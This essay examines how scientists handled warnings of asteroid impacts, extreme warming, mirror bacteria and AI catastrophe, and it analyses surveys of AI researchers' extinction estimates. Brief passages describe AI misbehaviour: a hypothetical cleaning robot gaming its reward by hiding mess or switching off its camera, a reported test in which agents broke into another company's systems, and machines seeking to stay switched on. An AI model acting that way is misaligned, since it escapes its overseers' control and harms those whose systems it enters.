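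In 1980, the physicist Luis Alvarez, whose bubble chamber no panel of peers would have approved, published a paper in *Science* with his son Walter and two chemists. They had found unusual amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids, in a thin layer of rock from the time the dinosaurs died out. They concluded that an asteroid about six miles wide had caused the extinction. In *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, Chapman (2004) names this paper and a 1981 NASA workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, as the two events that made the danger clear to many scientists.

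The workshop's members drafted a 90-page report but never published it. Some people later suspected NASA of suppressing it because it discussed using nuclear weapons to destroy asteroids. Chapman interviewed the people involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report. An outsider could easily have assumed that scientists had held it back to protect their reputations.

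In 1988 Chapman and the NASA astronomer David Morrison offered a talk on the present-day danger of asteroid impacts to a conference about the dinosaur extinction. The organisers rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort rational discussion of the past, and after an appeal they allowed only a poster. *Science* later declined to send the pair's main paper to referees, for reasons Chapman never learned. *Nature* published it in early 1994. This account is Chapman's own, and editors decline many papers without review. Neither man's career seems to have suffered much, as NASA put them in charge of a conference and a major study in the meantime.

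NASA did so because Congress told it to. An engineers' society had lobbied for better searches, and George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, had instructions added to NASA's 1990 legislation. In 1992, Morrison's committee proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. In 25 years, they would find 90% of the asteroids over a kilometre wide whose orbits cross the Earth's.

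A companion workshop on deflecting asteroids, held at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, damaged the subject's reputation. Participants included the physicist Edward Teller and other supporters of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Many of the speakers had relied on a flawed analysis by Teller's colleague Lowell Wood, which treated small asteroids as a great danger although they burn up in the atmosphere. The organisers kept reporters out, and the press concluded that weapons scientists wanted a new enemy now that the Cold War was over. Critics also pointed out that astronomers stood to gain new telescopes. This added to what astronomers called the "giggle factor", the tendency to laugh at warnings of an asteroid impact. Some of the derision was a reasonable response to bad science and obvious self-interest, but it also extended to Morrison's careful report.

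### Jupiter, and fifteen more lean years

NASA printed few copies of the two reports and issued no press release. In 1992 it had $1.5 million to improve the asteroid searches, but less than $500,000 remained when it made the awards in 1993. Wesley Huntress, who ran NASA's solar system exploration, thought work on the hazard competed with the basic research he preferred.

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter over a week. They left black spots as big as the Earth, which amateurs could see from their gardens. Congress asked NASA for a search plan before the last fragment had landed. Shoemaker's new committee proposed a ten-year programme for about $60 million. NASA sent the plan to Congress in 1995 but recommended not starting it because money was short.

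Currie worries that a young field's public mistakes will discredit it. Asteroid searchers made a bad one in March 1998, when they announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028 and withdrew the warning the next day, but the mistake seems to have helped them. At a congressional hearing in May, members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the problem, and in July NASA announced an office for near-Earth objects. The same year it formally committed itself to finding 90% of the kilometre-sized asteroids within a decade. But after a similar retraction in 2000, *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that astronomers still complained of the giggle factor and that NASA was spending only $2 million a year on the search.

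Some of the opposition to asteroid searches came from other astronomers. Money for the searches came from a grant programme of about $10 million a year for observing planets, and other applicants felt that looking for dangerous asteroids was not basic science and did not belong there. They could object without thinking the danger ridiculous, because they were competing for the same money and a list of orbits did not help with their own research.

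The table shows what NASA spent, not adjusted for inflation. The figures come from Chapman, NASA's budget documents and Dreier's (2019) *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*.

| Year | Spending, $ million | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1.4 to 1.8 | Four years after the Jupiter impacts |
| 2009 | 3.7 | Four years after Congress ordered a search for asteroids of 140 metres and more |
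| 2012 | 20.4 | NASA planned to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | 40.5 | NASA planned to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2019 | 157 | NASA was building DART, a spacecraft to test deflection |
| 2024 | 296.7 | NASA was building NEO Surveyor, a telescope to search from space |

Casey Dreier, who works on policy for the Planetary Society, an advocacy group, noticed that the arguments for searching for asteroids were no better in 2010 than in 2005, but that the human spaceflight programme by then needed asteroids to visit. NASA gave that as a reason in its budget requests for both early funding increases. The 2013 explosion of an asteroid over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk cannot explain the 2014 increase, because the White House had already settled the request. Dreier infers motives from timing and official wording, and he acknowledges that a 2010 National Research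 Council report also made the case for more money. He thinks Congress took up DART largely because a Maryland laboratory needed a new mission.

NEO Surveyor had earlier entered NASA's competition for planetary science missions several times without winning, because it was meant mainly to find threats while its rivals were designed to answer scientific questions. It went ahead only when planetary defence had its own budget. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) proposed cutting planetary science funding by almost a third from its 2024 level while slightly raising planetary defence funding. Congress then gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, more than the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. Without adjusting for inflation, that one-year sum is as much as Morrison's committee had wanted for 25 years. A House committee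 has proposed a further $283.7 million for 2027, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

Unlike most people who warn of catastrophes, astronomers who study asteroid impacts can find the dangerous objects one at a time and calculate where each will be for the next century. Each asteroid they rule out as a threat reduces the remaining risk. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, reported that halfway through its ten years, the search had found nearly 60% of the kilometre-sized asteroids for about $3 million a year, and that none of them threatened to hit Earth in the next few centuries. He added that people now called the survey a "no brainer", although nobody had thought so when he proposed it.

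### Extreme warming

Climate change research is a large, established field and is not ridiculed, but critics say its researchers avoid the most alarming part of the subject, extreme warming.

James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate laboratory, complained in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that scientists were too reluctant to speak publicly about the danger. An opposing lawyer in a court case had asked him to name one glaciologist who agreed that continued emissions would raise the sea by more than a metre this century, and he could not do so on the spot. Yet he said that scientists in the field had privately told him they were worried about the ice sheets. He also recalled that when the glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse, the researchers who called Mercer alarmist seemed to gain authority by it. After Hansen published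 a paper in 1981 on the effects of burning fossil fuels, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group, but he kept his post for another three decades.

That year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because it did not think the science could support a figure. To illustrate what this might leave out, Hansen calculated that if the ice sheets added one centimetre to sea level in the decade to 2015 and that amount doubled every ten years, they would add about five metres by 2095.

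In 2021 the IPCC put the likely sea-level rise by 2100, under very high emissions, at 0.63 to 1.01 metres, and could not rule out nearly two metres. The earlier range was too low, as Hansen had argued, but his five metres is still far more than the panel considers possible by then. The glaciologists he wrote about may have been reticent, or they may just have disagreed with him.

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), the historian Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that the caution is general. They reviewed comparisons of past projections with later measurements and found that scientists had underestimated important changes more often than they had overestimated them. They attributed this to the value scientists place on restraint and detachment. A dramatic result feels like a lapse, so researchers demand stronger evidence before endorsing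 it. Climate sceptics' accusations of alarmism presumably make this worse. The study relied on selected cases, including the West Antarctic ice sheet and Arctic ozone loss, so it doesn't show how common the habit is.

In two studies, published in 2021 and 2022, Florian Jehn and colleagues counted how often the IPCC's reports mentioned different amounts of warming. Warming of 3°C or more appeared less often than its probability would justify, and over the years the reports had shifted towards 2°C and below. Scientists may have feared seeming alarmist. They may also have been answering the questions governments put to them. In 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which aims to hold warming well below 2°C and if possible to 1.5°C, and then asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C.

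Luke Kemp, then at the Cambridge centre that Price had helped to found, drew on these counts in *Climate Endgame* (2022). He and ten co-authors wanted researchers to study whether warming could cause mass extinction, how it might kill people in very large numbers, how failures could spread from one society to another, and how to combine the answers in a single assessment. They also asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. The subject does not seem disreputable, since the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and several of its authors were among the best-known names in Earth science.

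Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that researchers already overstate the extremes. They mainly criticized the heavy use of scenarios in which emissions grow throughout the century. The best known, RCP8.5, assumes a huge expansion of coal use and leads to more than 4°C of warming by 2100. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters had argued in *Nature* in 2020 that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year, yet many studies of climate damage still treated it as the expected future. Kemp and his co-authors answered that catastrophic risks remained neglected and plausible.

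The two sides are partly counting different things. A study of wheat yields under RCP8.5 assumes extreme warming, but it may never mention a temperature, so a search for "4°C" could miss it. Such a study normally estimates a gradual loss, not what would happen if several harvests failed while two nuclear powers were in dispute, which is the kind of question Kemp wants answered. Researchers can therefore have overused extreme emissions scenarios and still have neglected extreme consequences.

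The world could also get very hot without high emissions. The IPCC's 2021 report estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably cause 2.5 to 4°C of warming, and it could not rule out more. If the true figure is near the top of that range, moderate emissions would be enough to pass 3°C. Burgess and colleagues' objection to coal-heavy scenarios does not apply to this possibility.

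In 2025 ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, committed £81 million to predicting climate tipping points, at which a gradual change becomes abrupt. The IPCC did not take up the proposal for a special report, but the outline of its next assessment includes a chapter on abrupt changes and on unlikely events with severe effects. Climate scientists already know how to study these physical questions. Studying famine, war and the collapse of states would also require political scientists and historians, and researchers who work across those fields face the usual penalties for interdisciplinary work.

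### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things use only one form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA are made of right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

Chemists already make individual mirror molecules. Drug developers are interested in them because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends not to notice them. A whole bacterium with the same properties could be very dangerous. It might multiply inside people, animals and plants that could not recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably be unable to infect it. It would be able to use fewer nutrients, which might or might not stop it.

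In December 2024, 38 researchers published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, supported by a 299-page technical report. They advised against creating mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these would be safe. Price had wanted critics of cold fusion to accept the same burden of proof.

Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the 38 included recipients of a $3 million NSF grant, awarded in 2019 to design, construct and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Two of the researchers, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had once hoped to help create mirror life. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, two former enthusiasts say they changed their minds when they learned how deadly the bacteria might be.

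*Wired* had already raised the idea in 2010, in an article on mirror cells with a headline suggesting that they might "kill us all". The NSF still funded an attempt to make them in 2019. There is no sign that biologists mocked the article. They may have considered the danger too remote to bother with.

The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria probably did so much better because of who wrote it. Sixteen members of national academies and two Nobel laureates contributed, and the group worked in immunology and ecology as well as synthetic biology, so a sceptical reader in any of these fields could find a respected colleague on the list. The group was also arguing against its own interests. People suspected asteroid hunters of exaggerating the danger to get money for telescopes, but critics could hardly accuse Adamala and Kay of doing the same for mirror cells.

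Most specialists could accept the premise that the immune system might fail to detect mirror bacteria, because chemists promote mirror drugs to investors on the grounds that it fails to detect mirror proteins.

It also helped that the paper was a Policy Forum, a type of article in which *Science* publishes arguments about policy, so it did not have to report a new experiment. An ordinary research paper making this argument would have faced the same demand for data as the paper on plastic-eating microbes.

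Heeding the warning also required little sacrifice from other people. According to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), a press release from one author's institute, the ability to build the bacteria is at least a decade away. No company sells them, and the authors did not propose restricting research on mirror molecules. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* takes the same position and adds screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA as a safeguard.

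Some biologists objected from the start. One expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *More than thirty scientists warn in Science* wanted the possible benefits of mirror life considered too. This expert had spent years engineering bacteria to clean up pollution, only to find that people rejected the whole idea. According to kz24.news' Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have said the biology is uncertain, because a mirror microbe's reversed molecules might hide it from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

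According to the same article, in 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that mirror cells might cause a catastrophe, the research organisation RAND published a strategy for preventing anyone from creating them, and a conference on the subject met in Singapore in September. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the American synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that nearly everyone agrees mirror life is a very bad idea, but finds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research. One difficulty is deciding where research should stop, because a mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins, would be valuable for producing drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror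 cell.

### What gave each subject its standing

Ridicule, the most recognisable part of Price's trap, appears clearly only in the asteroid case, and it was milder there than for cold fusion. Astronomers accepted that impacts happened, and an editor's refusal at *Science* did not prevent publication in *Nature*. Climate scientists are penalised for high estimates, but they can avoid the penalty by choosing a lower number without leaving the subject. The biologists studying mirror bacteria seem to have faced no penalty.

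Evidence had convinced most planetary scientists of the asteroid risk by about 1990. Sponsors in Congress then got the subject onto NASA's agenda, and the comet made the public take it seriously. The subject still received little money for another fifteen years, until it became useful to a more powerful programme at NASA. Improving the reputation of other neglected risks will probably be similarly slow to bring in money, because funders can take a warning seriously and still have other priorities.

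The warning about mirror bacteria was taken seriously without a visible event or direct data, because it had eminent backers and a plausible mechanism. This is encouraging for other unprecedented dangers, but few warnings will attract such a group. The mirror bacteria warning needed the support of people who had wanted to build the organism. Such people exist only when a technology is developed enough to have specialists but not so developed that their salaries depend on it. In an established industry, the people who know most about a danger would have much more to lose by warning about it.

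Data have settled parts of the argument about extreme warming, some for and some against the more alarming claims, and eminent scientists have been willing to write about it throughout. But the dispute continues, partly because estimates of the worst case affect what governments should do about fossil fuels. In asteroid research, by contrast, few people stood to lose from a telescope survey.

### Warnings that nobody remembers

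These histories are a poor sample. Writers who want to show that scientists laughed at a real danger choose asteroids because that warning was eventually accepted, and Chapman could write his account because research on the subject had continued.

Warnings that turn out to be wrong are less well remembered. In 1969 *Nature* published a letter from an American scientist, F. J. Donahoe, about polywater, the supposed new form of water that Ball later grouped with cold fusion. Donahoe feared that a small amount of it might convert the world's oceans, and he urged colleagues to handle it like a deadly virus until they had proved it safe. Polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities in it. His demand was much like the one the 38 biologists made in 2024, but hardly anyone mentions it in discussions of how scientists treat warnings.

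The ignored warnings that people remember can give a misleading picture of how often such warnings are right. Suppose scientists ignore 100 warnings, of which five are correct. If historians remember four of the correct ones and two of the 95 mistaken ones, then two-thirds of the remembered warnings were correct, compared with 5% of all the ignored warnings.

The selection would also miss a sound warning that someone abandoned in 1960 because of ridicule or lack of money, if the disaster has not happened yet, because no one would know to include it. So the famous examples probably exaggerate how often lone warnings are correct, and they also leave out the cases where these pressures were most effective at suppressing sound ones.

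The warnings about asteroid impacts, extreme warming and mirror bacteria convinced other scientists that the risks deserved study, but "vindicated" is too strong a word for them. No dangerous asteroid is known to be on its way, extreme warming may never happen, and nobody has built a mirror bacterium. A fairer test would start with every warning of a global disaster that scientists sent to a few journals and funders in a past decade, including the rejected ones, and trace what happened to each. It would still miss the warnings that scientists decided not to write down.

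## Research on catastrophic risk from AI

Outsiders usually cannot tell what scientists privately think of a danger they rarely discuss. AI is an exception, because researchers have answered anonymous surveys since 2016 about the chance that it will end in disaster. Over the same period, the subject has gone from an embarrassment to front-page news. The survey answers help show whether researchers kept quiet because they feared for their reputations or because they did not think the danger worth discussing.

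### A disreputable subject in a field that runs on benchmarks

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even cleverer one, which could do the same in turn. He thought people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes his condition that the machine remain sufficiently controllable. For decades hardly any computer scientists studied how to keep such a machine under control. Those who took up the question after 2000 worked mostly outside universities, at a small charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and on internet forums. An exception was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and published a widely read book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014.

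Many AI researchers thought it was silly to worry about catastrophic risk from AI. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best-known people in the field, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The joke has a point, since it is hard to do useful work on a problem so remote that nobody knows its details.

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" (getting a system to pursue what people actually want) were toxic words in machine learning, and that researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as science fiction. When a reader pointed to survey answers that seemed friendlier, they replied that their description rested mainly on Hendrycks's own experience, and that surveys do not always capture how people feel about a research area or those who work in it. Their account describes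 contempt but does not show that anyone lost a job, and Hendrycks himself did well.

Hendrycks and Woodside also described how machine-learning researchers make progress by agreeing on a measure of success, such as the share of photographs a program labels correctly, and competing to improve it. No such measure existed for whether a machine far more capable than any yet built would obey its owners. A doctoral student who studied that question had no benchmark to beat, and so no obvious way to earn credit, even from colleagues who thought the question was reasonable.

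In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues proposed a less speculative way to study AI risk in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They used a cleaning robot as an example. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may cover the mess up or switch off its own camera. It may knock over a vase because its designers didn't tell it to avoid breaking things, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting. Researchers could start studying each fault immediately in simple programs. Amodei and his colleagues wrote that discussing accidents didn't require extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that such scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

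*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed four problems "ready for research": making systems withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering systems, and reducing the dangers of deploying them. A year later Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had written it for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. He then went through many of the same problems again for receptive readers. This is better evidence than a general complaint about stigma, because a scientist is describing what he left out of a paper and why. Many of Kempner's grant-holders had done something similar with their applications.

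The recasting probably helped the subject a good deal, because referees can check a result such as a student making a program harder to fool. But such work can count as safety research whether or not it bears on any catastrophe, and the vocabulary has changed as a result. A long-standing member of the field writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people adopted "AI safety" around 2015, and that by 2021 "AI alignment" had become more popular because it referred more specifically to existential risk. He writes that he now has to say "x-safety" to avoid confusion.

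### From one sentence in 2023 to resignations in 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton was 75 and had just left Google so he could speak freely. If fear had kept people quiet, we would expect those with the least to lose to speak first, and to some extent they did. But journalists pay more attention to prize-winners, so less eminent people may have said the same thing without being noticed.

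The statement did not settle the argument. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek in September 2026, the "doomers" had seemed to be losing for most of the previous two years, while attention went to AI's economic effects. Then in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and other developers reported similar incidents.

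On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation. In a post with 24.1 million views, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. A current leader of one of Anthropic's safety teams then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Insider.gr. Paul Christiano, one of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Amodei, now head of Anthropic, called for slower development the same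 week. Ten years earlier, Christiano and Amodei had advised colleagues that they could discuss accidents without such scenarios.

The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at two of the companies, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders are frightened, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

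### What researchers write anonymously

AI Impacts, a small research organisation, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) reports 355 answers from the first round about how the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence" would turn out. Nearly four times as many people did not answer. Grace's team had kept the invitations vague and offered money so that people's views about extinction would not affect whether they took part.

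The later surveys reused nearly all the questions and added some about extinction, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The table gives the median answer.

| Survey | Outcome whose chance researchers estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | An "extremely bad" long-run result, such as extinction, assuming high-level machine intelligence arrives | 5% |
| 2022 | The same | 5% |
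| 2022 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI advances | 5% |
| 2022 | The same, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 10% |
| 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% |
| December 2024 | The same | 10% |

Although the median does not show it, the share of researchers who put at least 50% on an extremely bad outcome rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

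AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, of which 1,580 were usable. Across the three versions of the extinction question the average answer was 18%, and 51% of respondents said 10% or more. A quarter gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

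The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 exaggerates the change in opinion. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of them say 10% or more. The response rate also fell from about 14% to 10%. If the people who stopped answering were mostly the less worried ones, the median could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

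Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought the questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared the worst. Some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would come about. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it matters whether AI researchers think extinction is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Dietterich's refusal illustrates a problem with low response rates, because the average excludes the views of sceptics who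 decline to answer.

### How the question changes the answer

Dietterich's point about the assumption can make a large difference. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 25% chance of extinction if they do. The researcher should answer 25% to a question that assumes the machines exist and 5% to one that does not. Quoting the 25% as the overall chance of extinction overstates the researcher's estimate by a factor of five.

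The 2022 medians in the table are a plainer sign that respondents were not calculating. The median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, although the first event is one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Naming a cause apparently makes a disaster easier to imagine, which makes people think it more likely.

Forecast dates also depended on how the question was framed. In the latest survey, Portfolio reports, the median researcher gave 2042 as the year by which there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Employers would seem to have little reason to keep paying people for 56 years after machines could do everything better for less, and Grace's team could not fully explain the gap.

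Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend on the definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts' examples of catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina passed, so their estimates are less alarming than they sound next to those in Grace's surveys.

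A University College London study, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked researchers the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team received 3,718 answers in the summer of 2024 and sorted them by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5.1%). Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues call these results a corrective to the attention that extinction gets from the press and policymakers.

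The 3% figure undercounts people with related worries. A further 4% named alignment and control, 2% advanced AI, 1.6% safety in general and 1% disempowerment. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so all five together make up at most 12%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure gives an incomplete picture. The sample also has weaknesses. O'Donovan's team invited 99,516 preprint authors and reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that rate counts everyone who opened the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the analysis were about 4% of those invited, and they included social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields.

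Portfolio argues that the two surveys do not conflict, because someone can think extinction is quite possible and still worry more about everyday harms. Grace's results support this. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. So researchers in both surveys were much more worried about misinformation than about runaway AI.

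The survey answers remain hard to reconcile if one takes the probabilities literally. A 10% chance that everyone alive will die means an expected toll of about 800 million deaths, and few people who believed that would name deepfakes as their main worry. Some respondents may not think about harm in terms of expected deaths, and some may be thinking of a date long after their own lifetimes. But many who write "10%" probably have no settled belief in that number and mean only that the outcome is possible but rather unlikely, because the form asks for a figure.

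### Fear, disagreement or unfamiliarity

If researchers stay silent mainly because they fear their colleagues' reactions, they should express far more alarm in anonymous surveys than in public. The early surveys partly fit this prediction. In 2022, when the subject was still toxic according to Hendrycks and Woodside, nearly half of survey respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, a level of concern that was not apparent at the field's conferences.

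But other anonymous answers show that many researchers also gave the work low priority. In 2016 Grace's team showed respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous. Most agreed that he had identified an important problem, yet more than 60% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. They could have said otherwise anonymously, just as people could write "extinction" in the box on the London form, which about 125 did. For most of the field, then, silence seems to have reflected a low priority. Fear could still have silenced the minority who cared, which matters because a minority is enough to start a research subject.

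A third possibility is that researchers had never looked into the matter. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, two-thirds of them academics, and found that 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Arguments about AI catastrophe rely heavily on this idea. All the respondents knew something about machine-learning algorithms. Field concludes that much scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

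His data support this only weakly. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about a danger read about it. His own experiment provides some of the best evidence against his conclusion. He gave participants a short text, either a warning of danger by Russell or another writer or a neutral news article, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached that stage, but opinions based on ignorance ought to be easier to change than opinions based on a worldview.

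Price's reputation trap would also leave researchers unfamiliar with the arguments, but the surveys cannot show whether a researcher examined the arguments and found them weak or never looked because sensible people seemed to ridicule them.

Agreement with general statements is also a poor guide. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks and 42% that human-level AI is too far off to worry about. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. Researchers can say, even in public, that the field should be concerned without professional risk.

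### A field outside the universities

People who wanted to work on catastrophic AI risk before it was respectable mostly bypassed the universities' gatekeepers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, became the field's largest donor. It paid for independent institutes and for centres inside universities, and its own staff chose the recipients, so grants did not need approval from a panel of computer scientists. Researchers published on forums where anyone could reply the same day. From about 2015, company laboratories offered salaries and computing power that few universities could match.

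Years before the field's leaders took an interest in catastrophic risk from AI, this arrangement did what other funders have tried to do with golden tickets. That was a success, if one thinks the subject deserved backing.

Publishing on forums also removed the ordinary checks on this research. A forum post gets faster criticism than a journal article, but mostly from readers who share the writer's assumptions, and Goodstein saw the same lack of outside criticism weaken cold fusion research. Outsiders had little reason to read the posts, and academics who cited them risked ridicule. Conferences now have tracks for position papers, where unsympathetic referees can review such arguments. In companies, the difficulty is secrecy. Portfolio notes that employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts surveys because those companies publish less than they used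 to.

Relying on a few donors is risky. In 2022 the Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave out more than $100 million in its first months, much of it for work on catastrophic risks. FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and some researchers never received money they had been promised.

Donors can also influence opinion without meaning to. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, who later led the call for research on catastrophic warming, wrote a paper criticising their own field. They argued that its dominant approach depended on contestable assumptions about technology and the distant future, which a small, unrepresentative group had built into its definitions. They reported that many colleagues had read the draft generously and improved it, but that others, some of them senior, had tried to stop them from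 publishing it, largely for fear of offending the field's main funders. They said they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper.

Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether their colleagues' fear of being punished by funders was justified. They published the paper, and nobody has shown that a funder punished them for it. Some evidence suggests that funders would have been more tolerant than their colleagues expected. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI, and gave the top awards to two that argued against common reasons for alarm. But scientists in Kempner's study dropped topics even though their agency had stood by them. Researchers who depend on one funder guess what it wants, and they have fewer alternatives if they guess wrong.

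### The closure of the Oxford institute

Bostrom's institute lost its place at Oxford even though it had funding. In 2018 Open Philanthropy offered it up to about £13.4 million over three years. According to the institute's account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

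In a final report on the Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, blamed its closure on a clash between a fast-moving institute and slow faculty procedures. He wrote that one small grant took 308 emails before the institute could spend it, even after the donor and the university had approved it. The University of Oxford said that it had decided on closure after reviewing its structures, and that it valued the institute's contribution. Neither Sandberg nor the university cited contempt for the subject as a reason. In January 2023, a racist email that the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, had written in the 1990s became public and harmed the institute's reputation, but the freeze on its hiring and fundraising had begun at least two years earlier.

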